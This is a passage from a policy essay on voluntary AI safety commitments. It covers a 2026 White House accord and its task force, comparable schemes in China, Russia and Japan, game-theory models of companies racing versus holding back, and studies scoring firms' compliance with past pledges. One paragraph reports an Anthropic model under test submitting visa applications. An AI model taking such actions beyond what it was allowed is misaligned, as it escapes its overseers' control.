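On the day of the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

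Both the overseer and the committee seem to have become this task force. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, have also taken part in its work, bringing the number of officials to eight. All eight work for the administration, so none of them is independent of the president who made the deal. The task force also has a much wider job than overseeing the accord, since Trump wants it to keep America in the lead. Clayton is a reasonable choice for a scheme built on audits because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

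The task force's first action concerned an incident rather than the four layers. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

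Prompt reporting is a sensible thing to ask for, but it isn't one of the four layers, and the accord doesn't mention it. Within about two weeks of the signing, officials were telling companies to do it anyway, in language that sounded a lot like regulation, though they had no new legal power to require it.

On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

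By 31 December 2026, the first deadline, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also a little odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against.

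The first deadlines came a little over two months after the signing, while a federal agency would normally need far longer to write a regulation. This is the best evidence so far that agreement can be faster than regulation, though the companies have moved quickly only in setting dates.

Two signatories have done more than agree to dates. Anthropic announced in October that it had given staff from the evaluator METR access much like an employee's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Both companies acted before the deadline, and both might have done so without the accord. For Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the main progress is the shared timetable.

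### China, Russia and Japan

Other governments have made their own arrangements with AI companies, and some look similar on paper.

| | Drafted by | Signed by | What the state can offer or threaten | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (2026) | White House and developers | Six US companies | Contracts, export licences and goodwill; a law, if Congress and the president agree | Auditors hired by the companies; a federal working group |
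| China's AI Safety Commitments (2024) | AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body close to the industry ministry | 17 companies at launch, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei | Permission to launch, funding and contracts; fines and investigations under existing laws | Mainly the alliance; regulators separately review public chatbots |
| Russia's AI Code of Ethics (2021) | AI Alliance Russia, with government bodies | Sber, Yandex and other large firms first, then several hundred organisations | Subsidies and exemptions from rules; new laws and pressure on owners | A commission and ethics officers inside the signatories |
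| Japan's AI law (2025) | Government, advised by an expert council; passed by parliament | Nobody: the duty to cooperate applies to all AI businesses | Research support and guidance; investigation and publicity, but no fines | Government inquiries into harmful cases |

The AI Industry Alliance of China published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The alliance represents companies, but a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs its secretariat, so the ministry had a close link to the drafting. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and can't do. Most of these promises resemble those in the 2023 White House commitments.

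In China, however, some law came first. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot or similar service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Those rules are mostly about content, and the voluntary commitments extend to dangers that the rules hardly cover. But a Chinese developer makes these commitments to a state that already decides whether its products can launch, whereas American officials have no comparable power under the accord.

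Russia's code is older and much broader. An alliance of large companies drafted it with the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Centre, and the alliance's members signed it in Moscow in October 2021. It sets out general principles, such as keeping humans responsible for what AI does, and applies only to civilian uses. A commission promotes the code and tracks how it is implemented, and signatories can appoint their own ethics officers. The code was not written for frontier models, and universities and small firms have joined as well as big developers.

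The division between state and industry is also unclear in Russia. The state owns a majority of Sber, a founding member of the alliance and one of the country's main AI developers, so a code of ethics agreed between Sber and the government is only partly an agreement between independent parties.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, tells businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalty for those that don't. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate, give guidance and inform the public. Separate, more detailed guidelines for business, which two ministries issued in 2024, are voluntary.

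Japan has thus passed a statute before settling what companies must do, the reverse of the order that supporters of the White House accord have in mind. The statute gives officials a legal basis for asking questions, which the American task force lacks. In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora 2 from infringing the copyright in Japanese works. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control, so the episode doesn't show how much force such a request has.

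### Agreement when refusal is risky

A signature is good evidence that a company accepts a norm if the company could have refused and carried on as before. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call in November 2026, and they don't seem to have suffered for it. In a country where officials can hurt a company without passing a law or even giving the real reason, a signature is much weaker evidence.

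In April 2021, Chinese regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Three days later, they summoned 34 other internet companies and told them to correct their own conduct within a month. Over the following days, many of these companies published pledges to obey the rules. Some may well have meant them, but they made the pledges under pressure from regulators, so the pledges didn't amount to a consensus.

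Russian companies have faced similar pressure. In 2019 a member of parliament proposed a law that would have capped foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20%, which threatened Yandex, the country's largest search company. Yandex changed its governance so that a new foundation could block certain sales of shares and technology, and the bill's sponsor withdrew it. This was an ordinary regulatory threat, except that the bill was widely known to be aimed at Yandex. Two years later Yandex was among the first to sign the code of ethics.

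Democracies also pressure companies into following supposedly voluntary guidance. In 1965 the Japanese steelmaker Sumitomo Metal refused to follow the trade ministry's "guidance" to cut production. The ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, and the company gave way. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 now says that guidance depends on voluntary cooperation and bars officials from treating anyone worse for ignoring it. The ban is probably difficult to enforce, because officials who delay a permit in retaliation rarely record the reason. But a Japanese company can cite the law when it refuses.

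American companies have less protection from their government than one might expect. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI developers has few clear limits, and that limiting it is as urgent as limiting the companies. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Anthropic signed the accord while in dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. A company with federal contracts can worry about what the task force's leaders say they will not tolerate, even without a statute.

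Informal pressure can supply the penalty that a voluntary agreement leaves out, but it is better at getting companies to sign than to comply, because officials can see who has signed much more easily than who has complied. Suppose that signing costs a company 1, keeping the promise costs 12, and officials would inflict a loss of 20 on any company that openly refused, so the company signs. If officials would inflict the same loss for a broken promise but have only a 30% chance of noticing one, breaking it costs 6 on average, which is less than keeping it, and the company will not comply. Raising the penalty to 50 would make compliance worthwhile, but it would also make companies sign things they think are mistaken.

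Officials who punish companies informally also don't have to follow the text of the agreement. A company that fears such punishment will pay attention to whatever officials care about at the time, which might be safety or the chief executive's tone in interviews.

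## The case that only binding rules hold

Under a statute, a company at least knows in advance what officials can punish it for. But most people who want binding rules have a stronger reason. They think competition leads companies to abandon any promise that slows them down. Even an executive who sincerely wants to be careful can drop a precaution because a rival has dropped it.

When the White House accord came out, NPR reported that Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thinks the only way to reduce the harm is "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". He thinks the race drives developers to make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also doubts that self-policing will work, and expects incidents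 like the summer's hacking to do more harm as models improve.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, has worried about a similar race in autonomous weapons. In 2017 he helped organise an open letter in which 116 founders of AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, asked UN members to prevent it. A promise among the founders not to build such weapons would not have bound anyone who didn't sign.

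Some developers accept much of this argument. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said he would prefer everyone to slow down, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

### Companies that write their own standards

Critics also object that the companies write the standards they are judged by. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler writes that "power does not regulate itself" and calls for democratic institutions to write the rules for AI. The Brookings Institution, which published the piece, discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its donors.

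Under the Seoul commitments, a company sets its own danger thresholds, so it can move one when a model does badly and still say that it kept its promise. Under the White House accord, it also hires its own auditor and can presumably replace it. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, which gave it a strong financial reason not to upset its client.

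Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair because the accord doesn't specify any qualifications.

Few of these critics want to exclude companies from setting standards altogether. At a G7 meeting in mid-2026, AI executives proposed a common scheme for setting standards, with governments sharing some oversight with companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if government and civil society take part and someone can enforce the standards. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

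### Why two companies may both break a promise

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to hold back a dangerous model until they have tested it properly. Each can hold back or race. The numbers below are what each outcome is worth to A and B, in that order, counting everything they care about.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

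If developer B holds back, developer A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a promise beforehand makes no difference unless breaking it lowers the payoff from racing.

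Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a way to punish a breach. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and from then on always races. Let w be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one. The weight is lower if the company is impatient, or if it doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the promise forever is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

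Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

The company keeps its promise if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

That condition isn't demanding, but it assumes that B notices the breach after one round. If B takes two rounds to notice, A collects 5 twice before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − w²) + w², so w² must be at least 0.5 and w at least 0.71. If B takes four rounds, w⁴ must be at least 0.5 and w at least 0.84.

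A company might value the next round at 95% of this one and see an 80% chance that the rivalry will continue, which makes w 0.76. It would keep a promise if its rival could detect a breach within two rounds, but break it if detection took four. Self-written standards matter partly because a company that decides what counts as a breach can race for many rounds before a rival can be sure it has broken its word.

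A law can change the payoffs directly. If racing brings an expected penalty of more than 2, a company does better by holding back even in a single round. A smaller penalty that wouldn't restrain anyone by itself can still make a voluntary promise easier to keep. If the penalty averages 0.8 a round, racing alone is worth 4.2 and joint racing 0.2, so the weight a company must give future rounds for the promise to hold falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

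### When assurance is enough

Suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid a careless developer, or because its managers fear that an untested model could ruin them as well. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back, so it still races. Mutual restraint is stable once each company expects it, but so is mutual racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game.

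If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. A therefore holds back if p is above 0.5. A public promise or a visit from an inspector might raise p enough, even with no penalty for racing. When racing alone is worth 5 instead of 2, racing is worth 4p + 1 on average. That is always more than 3p, so in a single round A races however much it trusts B.

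Much of the disagreement over voluntary limits is therefore about whether racing alone is worth something like 5 or something like 2. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the game:

- High trust: each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate (p).
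- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate (the 3).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (the 0).
- Low advantage: a company that defects alone doesn't gain much (the 5 or the 2).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both defect (the 1).

Askell and colleagues suggest that developers should correct exaggerated beliefs about how far their interests conflict, work together on research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward high standards. They also suggest that being first could be worth less than executives think, because a later entrant can use the leader's research and may face less uncertainty about regulation.

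Their explanation of why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is more useful to Pascal's side. Those companies also want to reach the market early, but regulation, liability and customers together have made failures expensive for them. AI customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so more depends on liability and regulation.

### More rivals, and what they know about each other

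*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models any number of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses how careful to be, from no precautions to complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The more careful the winner, the lower the chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds another team winning. At maximum enmity, a rival's win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

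Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and the range of capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Weak teams gamble then, but a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. Enmity between teams also makes a big difference. When five teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

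More surprisingly, information about capability can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to cut corners. This is consistent with the repeated game, in which a promise holds better when companies can watch each other, because companies there learn whether a rival has broken its promise. Armstrong and colleagues' teams instead learn how strong their rivals are, in a race that happens once, with no promise to enforce. Ideally, an inspector would report breaches without revealing who is ahead, but that may be hard if the promise limits how capable a model may be.

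Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms with a different model. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because another firm's success would be worse still. The remedies they consider include mergers and ways for firms to commit themselves in advance. Each can help in some circumstances, though mergers would also concentrate the industry, which antitrust regulators may oppose.

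### When racing could ruin both companies

In newer work, the companies have more reason to fear the race itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can either "pace", keeping level with safety research, or race.

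If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing, because either would gain by breaking away. If the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the assurance game. If the risk is high enough, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so endless racing by both is no longer stable in the same way.

In a numerical example, a small gain is enough to keep an intermediate race going. Two firms that start level would each earn 0.40 by pacing together and 0.34 by racing, measured against their initial profits. If one firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader would earn 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up and 0.3448 by racing straight away. It would therefore reject the slowdown for a gain of about 1.5%.

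Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest models for a fixed time before deploying them. At intermediate risk, pacing may hold if this delay is short, but a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival can respond. Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. When the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay, because the firms would rather race.

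Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, is more pessimistic. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may keep racing until disaster is certain. The same happens if each strongly suspects the other of being a type that never stops. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

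In these models, firms that care only about profit can restrain themselves without a government, which counts against the strict claim that only binding rules hold. But the firms have to believe that the danger is high. If a developer thinks catastrophe is far-fetched, its rivals' promises won't slow it down, and it may well determine how fast the others move. The models also include only two firms, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of developers rushing to deploy first, whereas the accord has six signatories and other developers are outside it.

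There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

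The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants were, however, more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. This fits the argument that competition leads developers to break promises, but the researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed. The participants were also not running companies, and their unsafe choices put only themselves at risk.

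### What can go wrong with a law

Voluntary promises may fail, but that doesn't mean laws will do better. Askell and colleagues warn that bad rules can discourage innovation or even increase the danger to the public. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including by making models safer. A law that required today's safety methods could slow the development of better ones.

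The companies that the law is meant to restrain may also shape it. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from Cory Doctorow, a longstanding critic of big technology companies, and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. The two men disagree on most other things. A licence that costs $50 million would be a minor expense for Google but could put a small competitor out of business. That would leave fewer developers, which Armstrong and colleagues would generally expect to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so people who care mostly about that risk may mind this less than people who care about competition.

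Laws can also be poorly targeted. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes that federal standards for reducing risk cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. A law that binds companies also may not bind the officials who apply it. The paper warns that an administration with unchecked power over exports could ignore the new law and pursue its own short-term aims.

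National laws also have limited reach abroad. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules might lead countries to compete for them by regulating less. Chinese developers wouldn't have to move to escape an American statute. If a law makes A hold back while a foreign B races, A gets 0 instead of 1. But A would be in the same position if it held back because of a voluntary promise that B hadn't made, and a government can at least make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling in its market.

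The strongest objection to relying on law is that a statute without inspectors isn't much better than a promise. In the two-company game, the expected penalty for racing has to exceed 2 to deter it. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine a little above 4 is enough. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 40, eight times what a company gets from racing alone. If nobody inspects, no fine is large enough. If inspectors have to rely on tests that the company designed and ran, the company is still assessing itself, even though it reports the results to the government.

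### Tests that both sides could accept

People who trust promises and people who want laws could judge both by the same conditions: there are few parties, breaches are visible, the penalty is severe, and the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time.

The number of companies matters because restraint may fail if even one of them races. Suppose a company will hold back only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do the same is above 50%, and it gives each rival an independent 90% chance. If it is one of the accord's six signatories, the chance that its five rivals all hold back is 59%. With eight companies, the chance falls to 48%, and the company no longer holds back. Among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, it would be about 14%. A law has some advantage because it can also apply to companies that would never have signed.

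A rule has to be clear enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. A promise to publish test results before every release is clear enough. The accord's "robust internal controls" are not, and the phrase would be no clearer if Congress put it in a statute. Others also have to discover a breach quickly. If a round lasts about three months, roughly the time between major releases, a breach found only in an annual audit goes unnoticed for four rounds, and the weight needed to sustain the promise is then 0.84.

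To deter a breach, a penalty has to outweigh what the company would gain, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. The threat of losing a few large customers might be enough to make a company keep taking a minor precaution. Some laws would fail this test, too. California's Senate Bill 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company spending billions on computing. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide turnover, a substantial sum that a company might still pay to keep its place at the frontier.

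A long future is probably the hardest condition to meet. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said that the AI race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". An executive who believes the same about his company's race with its rivals has little reason to fear retaliation in later rounds. Askell and colleagues make the related point that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game that companies play only once. Fines would also deter much less in that case, because a company that expects to have won by the time a court rules can plan to pay them later. A government would need the power to block a launch beforehand to restrain such a company.

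## How far companies have done what they pledged

A company that breaks a promise risks a penalty only if somebody finds out. Several research groups have checked many companies at once by turning a set of promises into a checklist and searching for evidence on each item. They mostly agree about which promises companies can show evidence for, but it's much harder to tell from their scores whether the promises changed what companies did.

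### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

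The average company scored 52% in the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple (four of 30 points) to 83% for OpenAI (25 points), though Apple signed a year after the first companies and had only five months to publish anything. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
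|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Testing | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Social benefit | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Vulnerability reporting | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Weight security | 3 | 17% | 11 |

In the detailed scores of a longer version of the paper, Palantir gets full marks for weight security. Counting that score would raise the average to 23%, still the worst result in the table, and leave ten companies at zero.

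Anthropic's score for weight security shows how the percentages were calculated. It earned one point for cybersecurity because it had described measures for protecting its weights, such as controls that require two people to act together. It earned another because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. It missed the third, for limiting access to staff who need it, because the policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically applying them to weights. That point depended on the policy's wording, so Anthropic may well have restricted access all along. Two points out of three gave it 67%, which only OpenAI and Microsoft matched in the published results.

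A company's overall score is the share of the 30 points it receives, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than twice as much as weight security. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average company would score slightly below 50%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. One early signatory, Inflection, scored only 37%, but Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. The other six early signatories were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024, so the study can't separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum, or of being a large developer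 with a policy team.

### What a score based on disclosure can show

Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on most of them. It might have a good reason to withhold details, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help someone steal them.

A company's silence is stronger evidence that it hasn't kept a promise when companies that keep that promise usually say so. Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies take a promised precaution, and 90% of those say so publicly. Five companies that take it will be silent, along with the 50 that don't, so a silent company has only a 9% chance of having taken it. If only 20% of those that take it say so, 40 of them will be silent, and the chance rises to 44%.

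A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, works only if outsiders know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero for vulnerability reporting probably had little in place. Companies can protect their model weights without disclosing how, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. The 17% score for weight security is therefore better evidence that the public can't check the promise than that companies have broken it.

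Companies can also earn points while doing very little. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, but the promise was so vague that the programmes arguably met it. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft full marks for vulnerability reporting. They also gave companies credit for a constructive step even if other actions by the same company worked against it. Meta earned its point on child protection by partnering with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

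Some indicators don't suit the companies they are applied to. Anthropic didn't make models that generate audio or images, so it received all four watermarking points by default. Without that commitment it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, instead of 80%. Half of the 16 companies were in the same position, which explains much of the 92% average for watermarking. By contrast, companies that mostly don't develop their own models could still score zero on weight security for failing to describe how they protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

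Even a deserved point doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but it is hard to sell a model without doing that. Anthropic earned its point for protecting children by reporting child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and US law requires online services to report such material when they learn of it. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same large consortium run by the US government.

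Researchers can't tell whether a promise changed anything unless they know what companies did before signing or can compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. A list of practices at the end of 2024 provides neither. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether it differed from what they would have done anyway. Companies would probably exaggerate the difference, but outsiders could at least check a dated list of changes.

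### What companies reported about election deepfakes

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight commitments included detecting such content, responding to it, and being open with the public about their efforts. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported.

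The companies had three chances to report. About 85% answered a letter from Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The questions weren't identical, and the Brennan Center asked last, when companies may have been tired of answering. Still, some companies probably made more effort to answer Warner because he could propose a law.

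Companies that responded covered about two-thirds of the commitments on average. The Brennan Center marked each commitment as met, partly met or not reported, using the best of a company's answers and excusing companies from commitments that didn't apply to them. It took their claims at face value, so its ratings are generous. Even so, it marked many commitments as only partly met because the companies gave so little detail. Google described specific steps, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, without explaining what they did.

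Failing to report is worse here than in the White House study because the signatories had promised transparency. A company that reported nothing broke that promise, whatever it did about deepfakes. But the review can't show whether the accord protected any election. The Brennan Center notes that there is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024, which could have been true without the accord.

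### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easy to check, and 12 of the 20 signatories published one. METR found nothing from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

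The dates suggest that this promise changed behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they had little more to do. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. It is unlikely that all six happened to finish then for other reasons. A specific task and a public deadline seem to have been enough to get most of the signatories to publish a document, without any fine.

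The commitments in those documents are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100%, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

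Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

A company can score low without having broken a promise, because none of the companies pledged at Seoul to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by using provisions that others already have.

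The twelve companies produced the documents they promised, but left open much of what those documents were supposed to settle. Some of their weakest scores concern the risk thresholds that the Seoul text requires. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so it would be difficult to establish that a model had crossed the threshold. Most also kept their discretion over what to do if one did, including whether to pause.

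Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the document of test results that its framework had led people to expect. Their rankings also differ from those of broader assessments. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more generally, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had written more specific commitments than Google DeepMind, but this does not mean it was safer.

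Frameworks also change, sometimes without explanation. A company can improve its record by promising less if researchers score it against its current framework. Stelling and colleagues avoid this by using the same criteria each time, so a weaker framework should get a lower score. *Silent Revision* (2026) tries to measure changes that developers didn't disclose, using AI models to help code 710 rows of commitments. Of these, 249 were in dispute and needed another round of coding, so it can be hard to agree even on whether a promise has changed.

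### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ranking of AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded companies in the areas they knew, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

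| Company | Score | Grade | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
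| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

Signing alone is a poor predictor of where a company will rank. Z.ai signed at Seoul and Alibaba didn't, but they are almost level, while Mistral signed and came last. Publishing a framework is a better predictor, though xAI published one and still failed. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have a framework that regulators can read but that isn't public.

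The grades measure safety practice in general, so a company can lose marks for not doing something it never promised. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that disagrees with the institute about the ban will do worse on that indicator.

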